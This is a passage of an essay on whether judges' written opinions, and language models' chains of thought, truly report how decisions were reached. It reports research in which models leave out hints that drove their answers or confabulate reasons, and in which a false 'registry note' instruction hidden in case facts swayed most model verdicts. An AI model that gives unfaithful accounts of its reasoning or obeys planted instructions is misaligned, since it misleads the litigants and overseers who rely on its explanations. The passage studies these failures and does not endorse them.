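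Judge.AI avoids Hart's objection because it isn't meant to forecast human judges. It applies the statute, and citizens predict what it will decide. The objection is harder to avoid for a program trained to imitate judges. Zambrano's general model counts as wrong whenever it departs from the French judge's decision, as it did in about one ruling in eight. If the program replaced the judges, there would be no new rulings to compare it with, and nobody could say by that standard that it had made a mistake.

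Kieffaber's argument is weakest on unclear statutes. He says Judge.AI could resolve them in any way, even by flipping a coin, as long as it announces the result in advance and sticks to it. He adds that it could decide all its cases by coin flip and still be better placed than the present system to carry out the public's will over time. But few textualists would accept a coin flip in place of a clear statute, even if they knew the result in advance. They want the legislature's words to decide the case, so predictability cannot be the only thing they value.

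Kieffaber acknowledges that under his system past decisions would have no authority, appeals would shrink to a human check for obvious malfunctions, and the common law, which judges develop case by case, would disappear. He concedes that judges working with hindsight may well make better law than legislators trying to foresee every situation. He answers that citizens' questions to Judge.AI would expose flaws in the statutes, and the legislature would have to keep amending them.

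He would also keep juries, at least at first, to establish what happened, because he doubts that a machine could reliably tell whether a witness is lying. This limits the promise of perfect predictability. A tenant could learn for certain that a text message counts as notice, but if her landlord denied receiving one, she would still have to guess whom the jury would believe.

Judge.AI is supposed to explain its answers, but Kieffaber's argument barely depends on the explanations, since an announced coin toss would serve his purpose as well as a reasoned ruling. An answer without reasons covers only the question the citizen asked. If Judge.AI approves notice by text message without saying why, a tenant who used a messaging app or left a voicemail still has to ask. If a judge explains that any electronic message counts as writing, the tenant who used the app has an answer, and the one who left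 a voicemail has good reason to worry that the notice was invalid. Holmes thought lawyers put the lessons of past decisions into general propositions of this kind to make the prophecies easier to remember and understand.

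## Whether having to write an opinion changes the decision

Human judges, unlike Kieffaber's imagined machine, which could decide by tossing a coin, often claim that their reasons affect their rulings and that they sometimes give up a result because they can't justify it in writing. How well this practice defends judicial opinions against the charge of rationalization depends on how often judges give up a result and which results they give up.

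### Results that "won't write"

*Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) quotes the federal appeals judge Alvin Rubin, who described how judges read the briefs, study the record, decide to affirm or reverse, and then find that "it won't write". Rubin meant that they could not prepare an opinion "reaching the desired result in acceptable professional form". Richard Posner, another federal appeals judge, wrote that reasoning that seemed sound in a writer's head may look "half-baked" once written down, because rereading it makes the writer wonder how an audience would react.

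Rubin's test is whether other lawyers would accept the opinion. It works much like the discomfort Hutcheson expected to feel if no legal category supported his hunch. The test can prevent a result that has no decent legal argument behind it, but a judge who dislikes the landlord can still rule for the tenant for that reason if the email precedent gives her a respectable argument.

The fullest testimony comes from Patricia Wald, who joined the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in 1979. In *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995), she argued that the true test of a result comes when the judge reasons it out on paper, more than when the judges vote in private. In her account, writing constantly reminds the judge that others will hold her responsible for the logic. Wald thought it "not so unusual" for a judge to change "an originally intended rationale or result"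 partway through writing.

That sentence covers both judges who change the result, so that writing the opinion affects who wins, and judges who change only the rationale. The latter keep the same winner and find a better argument, which is what the realists accused judges of doing. If a judge would have ruled for the tenant even without her first reason, she might well have done so without the new one. Wald doesn't estimate how often each kind of change happens.

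Records that some US Supreme Court justices kept of their private votes show cases in which the result changed while the opinion was being written. In *Lee v. Weisman*, Justice Anthony Kennedy first voted with a majority of five to allow prayers at public school graduations, and he took on writing the opinion. Justice Harry Blackmun's papers, which the Library of Congress opened to the public in 2004, include a note in which Kennedy said his draft "looked quite wrong". Kennedy wrote the opinion for the other side instead, and in 1992 the Court held the prayers unconstitutional, five to four. Blackmun had also switched sides in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority*. He set out to write that Congress could not impose federal wage rules on a city's transit system, changed his mind while working on the case, and in 1985 wrote the opinion holding that it could.

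Kennedy's note is much better evidence than a judge's general remarks about writing, because he wrote it at the time, to a colleague who knew his first vote, and his switch reversed the outcome. But he had months to think about the case as well as write about it. He and Blackmun also each held the deciding vote, and a justice who was never sure of his first vote might have changed it without drafting an opinion.

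### What writing does to an argument

Oldfather explains how writing might produce such reversals by drawing on the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who distinguished two ways of writing. Inexperienced writers mostly put down what they already know. More practiced writers rework their knowledge as they go, because trying to explain a point forces them to examine it. For instance, a writer who tries to define a key term for her readers may discover that she has no clear idea what it means.

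In the tenant's case, the judge might begin by writing that a text message is as good as an email. When she tries to explain why, she may find that the appeals court relied on the fact that the landlord in its case had given the tenant an email address for notices. The landlord in her case never gave out a number for texts. She had read that passage before, but she didn't need it until she had to write down her reason.

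Three experiments from outside legal research support this account. Winston Sieck and Frank Yates found that people who wrote out their thinking were less swayed by how a problem was worded, probably because writing made them use information that the wording had made less noticeable.

But explaining a choice can also make it worse. In research by Jonathan Schooler and others, people who had to describe a face became worse at recognizing it, apparently because they concentrated on features that are easy to put into words. Sieck and colleagues similarly found that people judging whether two stories were analogous paid more attention to surface similarities, and less to deeper ones, when they had to justify their answers in writing. This should worry lawyers, because applying a precedent means judging an analogy. The surface similarity between a text message and an email is easier to write down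 than a judgment about how landlords and tenants normally deal with each other.

Oldfather concludes that writing usually improves a legal decision or makes no difference, but may harm decisions that depend on weighing many facts that are hard to put into words. A judge might then settle on reasons that are easy to state, lose sight of better ones, and feel more confident than before. He warns that few studies have tested written justification and that none of the experiments he relies on resembled a court. If he is right, writing helps least with fact-finding, where Frank thought judges had the most freedom and appeal courts had the least control.

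### Changed votes in the justices' papers

The political scientists Saul Brenner and, later, Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck used Supreme Court justices' papers to systematically compare the votes cast in private conference with the published votes. Justices usually voted the same way both times. When they switched, they more often joined the conference majority than left it, so a switch usually made the majority larger without changing who won.

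An invented example shows how much the share of votes that change can differ from the share of results that change. Nine justices decide 100 cases, which gives 900 votes, and 70 of these change before publication. In 50 of the 70, a justice on the losing side joins the majority, which cannot change the result. In the other 20, each in a different case, a justice leaves the majority, but only five of those majorities were five to four. About 8% of the votes have changed, but the winner has changed in only 5% of the cases.

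Even the five reversals may have little to do with the act of writing an opinion. One justice writes the majority opinion in each case, while most of the others read drafts. A justice who switches after reading a colleague's draft may have found its argument convincing, in which case the written reasons changed a vote, but not the writer's. Or she may have decided that a lone dissent wasn't worth the trouble, or received a concession in return for her support.

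Wald describes this bargaining on her own court, where an opinion needed the agreement of at least two of the three judges to count as precedent. Its author would therefore choose whichever rationale could win a second vote, even if she preferred another. In close cases, a judge who disliked the result might accept it if the opinion avoided a legal doctrine he disliked more. Some would-be dissenters accepted a result as long as the court didn't make it a precedent.

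These trades affect the published reasons as well as the vote counts. When a judge gives up her preferred ground to gain a colleague's signature, the opinion omits the reasons that persuaded her and may omit those that persuaded him. Wald wrote that a majority author's best lines are often cut. Her description of judging is less flattering than the phrase "it won't write" suggests. She said that judges would like to follow the facts and logic wherever they lead, but that in virtually all cases an appeals judge shapes her material and picks her words to foreshadow the result.

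To isolate the effect of writing, a researcher could compare the justice who drafts the majority opinion with the others who initially voted the same way. If drafting exposes bad arguments, the author should change sides more often than they do. But the justice who assigns the opinion may give it to the least certain member of the majority to try to keep her vote, and an uncertain justice is more likely to switch whether or not she writes the opinion.

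### Experiments that ask for reasons first

An experimenter can avoid that problem by choosing at random who has to write. Zhuang Liu did this with serving Chinese judges. His doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu 2016), contains an early version of the article he published in 2018 and gives detailed results for 145 judges from Zhejiang province.

The judges read about a case in which three men robbed Ms. Long as she sat in her car. She chased their motorcycle to get her money back and hit it, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defense or gone too far and committed manslaughter. Half of them also read that she was an official and that the stolen 80,360 yuan came from a bribe she had solicited that day. Another court would try the bribery, so it should not have affected this case.

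Within each half, Liu randomly assigned judges to rule immediately, write their reasons first, or wait at least a minute before ruling. The table shows the average sentences and how much more often judges convicted Ms. Long when they knew about the bribe.

| Procedure | Sentence, no bribe mentioned | Sentence, bribe mentioned | Difference in sentence | Difference in conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
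| Ruled at once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years | 15.2 points |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years | −2.9 points |
| Waited first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years | 14.3 points |

Writing reasons first removed about three-quarters of the bribe's effect on the sentence. This evidence is only suggestive, because a reduction that large would occur by chance between 5% and 10% of the time if writing made no difference. The differences in conviction rates are weaker evidence. None was statistically significant, and each group had only about 24 judges, so one judge could move a group's rate by four points. Liu's experiment therefore gives some reason to think that writing can reduce bias in sentencing, but doesn't establish that it changes whether judges convict.

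The judges who merely waited gave sentences as even as those of the judges who wrote, which is harder to reconcile with the usual defense of opinions. The pause, rather than the writing, may have helped, in which case a court could get much of the benefit by making judges wait. Liu suggests that writing works by making judges deliberate. The judges who wrote took about 322 seconds on average, compared with 206 for those who ruled at once, so he tested a short note rather than a full opinion.

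Liu also tested whether writing makes judges ignore anything unpleasant about a defendant. In a second case, a man whose wages were three months late had stolen from his co-workers. Some judges learned that he had recently served a prison term for theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. Under all three procedures, they gave sentences roughly a year longer than judges who weren't told. Writing apparently weakened the influence of a fact that judges should ignore, but not the influence of a relevant one.

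In Ms. Long's case, the judges who wrote first were less confident in their rulings (64%) than those who ruled at once (72%). Liu takes this as a sign that their reasoning conflicted with their first reaction. The lower confidence also counts against Oldfather's worry that writing makes people more confident without improving their decisions. In the theft case, where the judges' first reaction agreed with the law, those who wrote first were no less confident.

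In another experiment in the dissertation, every judge gave both a ruling and reasons, and Liu varied only which came first. In the case they decided, a poor man had injured someone while rushing his pregnant wife to the hospital on a motorcycle. The victim spent 56 days in the hospital, and the law required the man to pay more than he could easily afford. Judges who wrote their reasons first kept closer to the law than judges who ruled first. The order therefore seems to matter, even though a judge who rules first can still be faithful. This also bears on the war-crimes experiment because, as Liu points out, Spamann and Klöhn collected the reasons after the judges had ruled, when it was too late for a judge who couldn't justify a ruling to change it.

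Two related experiments make it harder to say what produced the effect. In one, judges also ruled less impulsively after answering a difficult question about a legal definition unrelated to the case. If that result is sound, thinking like a lawyer may matter more than justifying the particular ruling, though psychologists have had trouble repeating many experiments that rely on such indirect prompts. In the other, telling some judges that students in a legal writing class at Peking University would discuss their decisions had no detectable effect. Posner and Wald both thought that judges write more carefully because they imagine critical readers, but Liu had promised these judges anonymity, so they had little reason to fear embarrassment.

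The motorcycle case also raises the question of whether following the law more closely is always better. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that earlier researchers had studied whether giving reasons protects judges from bias, but not whether it makes them less willing to depart from a formal rule that produces an unjust result. They designed and preregistered four experiments to test this.

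In the kind of case Katz and Zamir have in mind, a lease requires notice on paper, but the tenant is in intensive care and can only send a text. A judge who only has to announce a winner can excuse the tenant, but one who has to write an opinion must explain why the rule doesn't apply, and the next tenant, who simply forgot, will quote that explanation. The judge may therefore decide to apply the rule, or she may use the opinion to work out a narrow exception for emergencies. For this reason, Katz and Zamir also examined whether a precedent that bends a rule in a hard case affects a later case where the rule causes no injustice, and whether giving reasons changes that effect. The discipline of writing can lead a judge to abandon a fair result because she can't reconcile it with the rule, just as it can lead her to abandon a prejudice.

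### The hunches that get through

Judges remember the hunches they couldn't support in a written opinion, but not the improper ones they justified easily, because they never recognized those as improper. Readers can't supply the missing evidence, since courts don't publish the drafts that judges abandoned.

Suppose that in 100 cases, a judge begins by favoring one side because of something the law requires her to ignore. Writing the opinion might lead her to abandon 80 of those hunches, or only five. If only five, the other 95 improper results would appear in competent opinions that look like all the others. Either way, she could truthfully tell an interviewer that she has changed her mind while drafting. We can't tell from such testimony, the justices' papers, or Liu's experiments which figure is closer.

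In experiments by Liu and Li, judges found legal arguments for biased rulings, which shows that having to write an opinion does not stop every hunch. Writing is likely to check hunches least where the law allows more than one result, because the first opinion a judge attempts will probably succeed.

Having to write an opinion can also make a judge abandon a good hunch. An experienced judge may sense that a witness is lying or that a contract means something other than its literal words, but drop the point because she can't explain why. Counting how often a judge changes her decision while drafting would show that writing changed her mind, but not whether the new decisions were better.

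### When someone else writes the draft

Wald warned in 1995 that judges were already skipping much of this discipline. In the year to September 1994, the federal appeals courts issued 7,019 published opinions and 20,114 unpublished ones, which were short dispositions that lawyers could not then cite as authority. She wrote that law clerks drafted most of the unpublished ones and that courts produced the vast majority of them within hours or days. She thought that explaining a "preordained result" so quickly left little room for second thoughts. Scholars usually study published opinions, so they are looking at the cases where writing had the best chance to change the outcome.

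Clerks draft many published opinions too. Oldfather suspects that editing a draft tests an argument less thoroughly than writing one, though he calls the question open. An editor starts with complete sentences and a finished argument, and can improve both without asking whether the other side should have won. Posner was harsher, describing delegation as a traditional way for judges to avoid facing the consequences of their decisions.

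A clerk can still provide some of the discipline, because if she can't make the argument work, she can tell the judge, who may reconsider. But in the 2018 version of his study, Liu reports an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of reasons, much as American judges delegate to clerks, and delegation reinforced their biases. A judge who expects somebody else to find the reasons may feel less need to check that they exist. If so, delegation both removes the benefit of writing and makes the judge more willing to trust her first reaction.

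Drafting by language models could take this further. A clerk may hesitate to defend a weak result, but a model told to justify a ruling for the landlord will usually do so fluently, and will do the same for the tenant. It may also invent authority, as happened in draft orders from the chambers of two American federal judges. When a judge can't write an opinion, it is often because she can't find a case that supports it, and an invented case hides the problem that should have stopped her. The Shenzhen court that has a model justify its rulings follows the sequence the realists described, with the decision first and the reasons after, though its judges can still change their minds while revising.

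Few of the American judges in the federal survey reported drafting with AI, but some judges have consulted it on particular points. *The invisible co-judge* (Mixon, 2025) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom, in an insurance case called *Snell*, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping and published the exchange. In *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 case about a dog in a hot car, a dissenting judge used ChatGPT as evidence of what people commonly know about the danger. The majority used ChatGPT to show that its answers were inconsistent.

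Mixon, a senior attorney at a California appeals court, fears that such consultations put an "invisible co-judge" in the courtroom, but the judges in these two cases told readers what they had asked. *Ross* raises a different concern, because judges on opposite sides consulted the same program and each found support for their own position. There is no sign that using it made anyone reconsider.

In March 2025, a California court task force sought comment on a model policy that would require courts to disclose when AI contributes substantially to a public document. The losing party would then know who wrote an opinion, but disclosure wouldn't replace the judge's own attempt to write it, which might fail.

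A judge could instead make the test harder by asking a model for the best opinion against the result she favors. In an experiment that Liu cites, car experts were less influenced by an irrelevant price when they had to discuss reasons against it. Nobody has established that judges would respond the same way to a machine's opposing draft, and a busy judge may skim it. Quebec's more cautious rule against letting AI draft the reasons preserves the stage at which Kennedy found that his draft looked wrong, at least for judges who still write their own drafts.

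## Whether language models' stated reasons report how they reached their answers

Researchers can test a language model's reasons more thoroughly than a judge's. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing one detail, rewrite its reasons before it answers, and read or alter the numbers it computes while answering. Most of these experiments use exam questions rather than lawsuits, and most examine the chain of thought, the steps a model writes before its final answer.

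### Planting a hint in the question

A hint test applies the counterfactual test of stated reasons to an exam question. Researchers ask a model the question, then ask it again with a cue that should not affect its answer, such as a remark that the answer is probably C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the remark.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used such cues in 2023 on two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they ordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter on new questions where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

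Reasoning models, which developers have since trained to write long chains of thought before answering, can still leave out what influenced their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two of them by putting six kinds of hint into questions. When a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete.

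Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the same six kinds of hint on twelve open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. Of the questions, 300 came from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that contained one. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

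The rate also depends on which part of the output is counted. Young's keyword count found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. Under either explanation, a litigant who received only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgments.

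The measured rate of disclosure also depends on what researchers count as disclosure. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The content of the hint can matter even more. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. A judge might do the reverse, since judges have most reason to leave out the influences that look worst.

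Barez and colleagues, citing Zaman and Srivastava, acknowledge that hint tests may exaggerate the problem. A chain of thought can omit the hint and still contain steps that affected the answer. If a remark about option C leads a model to work through C and produce a good argument for it, that argument may have helped determine the answer, even though the account is incomplete without the remark.

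### Finding the answer before the reasons

Hint tests do not reveal whether the answer was settled before the model wrote its reasons. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer inside the model before it had written any reasons. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four kinds of two-choice question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

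Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the colon, the model has processed the whole question but written none of its reasons. Its internal state at that point is a long list of numbers, or vector. Cox and colleagues recorded this vector for 500 questions and let the model finish each one. They then averaged the vectors for the questions it went on to answer yes (μ_yes), did the same for those it answered no (μ_no), and subtracted:

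w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is the direction in which the "yes" states differ from the "no" states. For each of 500 new questions, they took the vector x at the colon and measured how closely it pointed in that direction:

s = cos(x, w)

A high score, s, predicts that the model will answer yes. They graded the predictions by AUC, the chance that a random question the model will answer yes to scores higher than a random one it will answer no to. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

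| Type of question | AUC before any reasons | Accuracy without written steps | Accuracy with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this behavior socially acceptable? | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

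For the first two types of question, Cox and colleagues could predict the model's answer almost perfectly before it had written any reasons, and writing them hardly changed its accuracy. For logic questions, the predictions were much weaker, and writing out the steps improved the model's accuracy.

An accurate prediction does not prove that the model had already settled on an answer, any more than a lawyer's accurate forecast proves that a judge has. Cox and colleagues therefore altered the model's internal state as it wrote, adding a multiple of w at every token to push it toward the answer it had not given. This often flipped the answer, and more often than an equally large push in a random, unrelated direction did.

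The model's stated reasons changed too. In one example, the unaltered model correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, while the altered model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, and it resembles how Jerome Frank's trial judge wrote findings of fact to suit a result. In other cases, the altered model stated true premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them.

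This is good evidence that the direction w influences the answer, but weaker evidence that the state at the colon had already fixed it, because Cox and colleagues kept pushing while the model wrote. Random pushes also flipped many answers, approaching half at high strength, as one would expect if the model could no longer reason and was guessing. When they repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, neither kind of push flipped many answers.

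### When the written steps do the work

Some problems have steps that must be done in order. To find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimeters, you must find that the third side is 13 before adding all three to get 30. A model can use the 13 in later calculations if it writes it down, but if it must answer at once, it has to fit every step into the limited computation behind a single token, and it will fail on a long enough problem.

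This is clearest on the logic questions. Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two Gemma models, answered 65.4% of them correctly without written steps and 89.6% with them, so the steps must have contributed to many of those answers. Yet its answers to these questions were also the easiest of the five to predict in advance, with an AUC of 0.878. On the sports questions, too, the models' answers were fairly predictable, but written steps still raised accuracy by about nine points.

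Cox and colleagues also edited the chain of thought directly. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed the answer no more than 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a chain containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The models could usually reach those answers without any steps, so a chain of thought can change a model's answer even when the model does not need one to reach it.

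Whether an explanation is "post-hoc" is therefore a matter of degree. Researchers can test how predictable the answer was before the model wrote its reasons, how much accuracy the model loses without them, and whether different reasons would have changed the answer. The results of these tests can conflict, even for the same question. They also vary by task, so results from an exam on chemistry or sports are weak evidence of how a model would decide whether a text message counts as written notice.

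Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested this variation on a larger scale in *RFEval*. They inserted plausible but flawed reasoning at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. They tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 7,186 problems across seven tasks, including 1,082 multiple-choice questions about legal decisions. A model counted as faithful if it met two conditions. Its reasoning and answer had to agree, both with and without the insertion, unless it identified the step it was rejecting. The inserted reasoning also had to change either the position the model took in its own reasoning or its final answer.

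By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and answer did not fit together. The failures were concentrated in mathematics and code and less common in law. This is compatible with the finding that written steps matter most for logic, because the two studies measured different things. A model that silently ignores a planted arithmetic error and gives the right answer is unfaithful on Han and colleagues' test, because its answer does not follow from its written reasoning. Most users would still prefer that answer to a wrong one that follows faithfully from the error.

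The better results in law may also be less reassuring than they look. A planted legal argument may be nearly as defensible as the one it replaces, unlike a planted arithmetic error, which is plainly wrong. A model could therefore score well on legal questions partly by following whatever argument appears in its chain of thought.

Han and colleagues found that larger models' reasons were not reliably more faithful, and that a model's accuracy poorly predicted its faithfulness. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, sometimes made its reasons less faithful without making its answers less accurate. The researchers could not run their standard test on commercial models of the kind a court might buy, because the companies' systems make it hard for outsiders to edit the chain of thought.

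### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone has verified it. In their view, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the result. They divide this into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would not leave the answer unchanged.
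- Causal dependence: the answer depends on the stated steps rather than on something else.
- Completeness: the account discloses every critical cause, though it need not describe every calculation.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the standards of its field, such as logic or law.

The last condition fits poorly with the others, because a model that misreads a statute and accurately reports the misreading has given faithful reasons for a bad answer. Barez and colleagues partly concede this. They say soundness is not strictly required, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

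Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it reached the correct sum by combining something like a memorized table of approximate sums with a separate calculation. When they asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying digits from one column to the next, as taught in school. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, it gave a plausible account of how someone might have done it, but the account didn't match the method it had used.

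According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be highly informative for monitoring a model even if it does not mirror the internal computation. Barez and colleagues accept this use and also recommend chains of thought for communicating with users, but they object to relying on them as an account of the computation. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought relied on them in this way. Only 13 of the 1,000 papers concerned law or finance, and three of those 13 were among the 217. GPT-4o, a language model, classified the papers from excerpts.

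The disagreement depends largely on what the reader needs. A developer watching for cheating can benefit from chains of thought that expose it most of the time. The stricter standard is right for a tenant who has lost her deposit, because she wants to know why she lost this case, and reasons that are informative on average don't help her much with that.

### Swapping the law in a legal question

In research, an "LLM judge" is usually a language model that grades text, for example by choosing the better of two summaries, rather than one that decides court cases. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave such graders the same summaries with true, false or meaningless labels attached. The labels shifted both the graders' rankings and their explanations. Requiring a grader to write down and lock its evidence before scoring made it much less sensitive to the labels. This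 is at least consistent with Zhuang Liu's finding that human judges who wrote their reasons first gave less biased sentences.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran the test closest to a legal ruling in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They swapped the legal authority in questions put to seven open-weight models and checked whether the verdict changed. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's medical correspondence without his consent. The model is asked whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applied the articles should probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

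When Sadhu and colleagues told the models to name the governing authority, they named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and task. The verdicts changed much less consistently:

| Task | Verdicts that changed after the swap |
|---|---|
| Choosing the holding that fits a passage from a US court decision | 0% to 21.7% |
| Human-rights violations and the subject matter of US Supreme Court cases | 30% to 76.7% |
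| Whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given obligation | 43.3% to 50% |

These figures do not measure unfaithfulness directly. A state can violate both articles or neither, in which case the verdict should stay the same, and Sadhu and colleagues treat the rates from their unrestricted samples as only descriptive. The low figures in the first row are especially hard to interpret. For that row, the researchers replaced the name of the precedent with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text and the possible answers unchanged. A careful lawyer might well give the same answer, because the text still describes the legal point.

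Some of the models' apparent sensitivity to the law is probably instability. For one pair of human-rights articles, swapping the article changed 31% to 59% of verdicts, but rewording the question without changing the facts or the law changed 14% to 23%. The differences between models are also uncertain, because each model was tested on only 30 cases per pair of authorities.

The results still support the limited conclusion that naming the right article is poor evidence that the verdict depended on it. Returning to the article later in the reasoning is no better evidence. Among six models tested on the same pair of articles, the one whose verdicts changed most often ranked fourth in how often it named the article again after its internal state had settled on a verdict. Spamann and colleagues' war-crimes experiment suggested that judges' citations, too, were at best a weak sign that the precedent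 had affected the ruling.

Sadhu and colleagues also hid a false "registry note" in the facts, with an instruction to find a violation whatever had happened. The verdict matched the note in 73% to 96% of cases. About half of the sampled cases were real violations, so some verdicts would have matched without the note, but the highest rates leave little doubt that it influenced many of them. A litigant who slipped such a note into a filing would gain an unfair advantage.

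None of these tasks requires the model to write a judicial opinion. In the Supreme Court task, for instance, it only has to say whether a case belongs to a category such as criminal procedure. Nobody appears to have published a counterfactual test of full judicial opinions written by a language model, so it is unknown how often such opinions omit what decided the case.

At the court in Shenzhen, a model writes reasons for a decision someone else has already made. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar task in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They gave a model ordinary questions with their answers and had it write reasoning that led from one to the other. To measure how much the reasoning depended on the answer, they calculated how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token. Telling the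 model not to reveal the answer until the end made the reasoning repeat fewer of the answer's words but depend on the answer more. If the same happens with legal reasons, telling a model to sound open-minded could make its reasons depend more on the decision it was given, while making that dependence harder to see.

### How advocates sway a model

A judge should listen to both sides without simply ruling for the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how well models do this. They chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty other set-ups, some of them the same models with different settings, then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

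Since each advocate argued for either side at random, it should have won half of its contests if the quality of its arguments made no difference. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that even split:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of contests. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 and the other 25, p is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to more than 90% of contests, depending on which model decided the case.

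In all eight direct contests, an advocate that had seen the arguments from the real appeal won more often than the same advocate without them, though usually by a small margin, so the legal content seems to have mattered somewhat. But GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive advocate to the deciding models, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates are an uncertain standard, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons.

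The order of the arguments should make no difference, but reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. At the low end, this may be ordinary variation between runs. In one setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its ruling in 11% of trials, but without any arguments it gave its usual answer only 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs on an identical file would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments, yet reversing the order changed 18% of its rulings. Ordinary variation probably can't explain that, unless the arguments made its rulings less stable.

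Suttle and Lillis did not check whether the models' reasons mentioned such influences. If reversing the order changes who wins, an opinion that discusses only the merits omits something that affected the result. They also noticed that a model occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning that favored the other. They treated the named winner as the ruling and did not count the contradictions, because counting them would have meant reviewing about 24,000 trials.

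### Accurate rationales that lawyers cannot use

Researchers can work out which parts of the case file affected a model's answer instead of asking the model for its reasons. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) did this with LEGAL-BERT, a language model they trained to classify human-rights cases as violations or non-violations. The model doesn't write reasons. They used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to extract the fragments of text that seemed to matter most to its classification.

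To check the fragments, the researchers first gave LEGAL-BERT only those fragments and measured how much of its confidence remained. They then removed the fragments from the full text and measured how far its confidence fell. MaRC did best on both measures. It scored 0.61 for the fragments alone and 0.78 for their removal (higher is better), compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for fragments chosen at random. By these measures, MaRC had found text that influenced the classification.

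A legal expert then read the fragments from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. In seven of them, the expert judged that MaRC's fragments neither supported a finding of violation nor gave enough information to reach one. ISR's fragments did neither in nine cases. Many were scraps such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. Another expert, working from the same facts, had picked out whole paragraphs that explained what had happened and in what order.

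Hint tests show that chains of thought can be persuasive without being accurate. MaRC's fragments have the opposite problem. A litigant who received them might have a fairly accurate record of what influenced the program, but she still could not tell why she had lost or what to argue on appeal.

Ten cases and one evaluating expert are too few to establish how often this happens. The researchers also removed the highlighted text and retrained the program, and the results conflicted with the first two measures on which technique was better. The fragments may be unhelpful because the techniques extract them badly, because LEGAL-BERT relies on details that no lawyer would consider, or both. LEGAL-BERT is also a much older and smaller kind of model than those that write chains of thought, so even if it does rely on such details, that does not show that newer models do.

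## Judges and language models deciding the same cases

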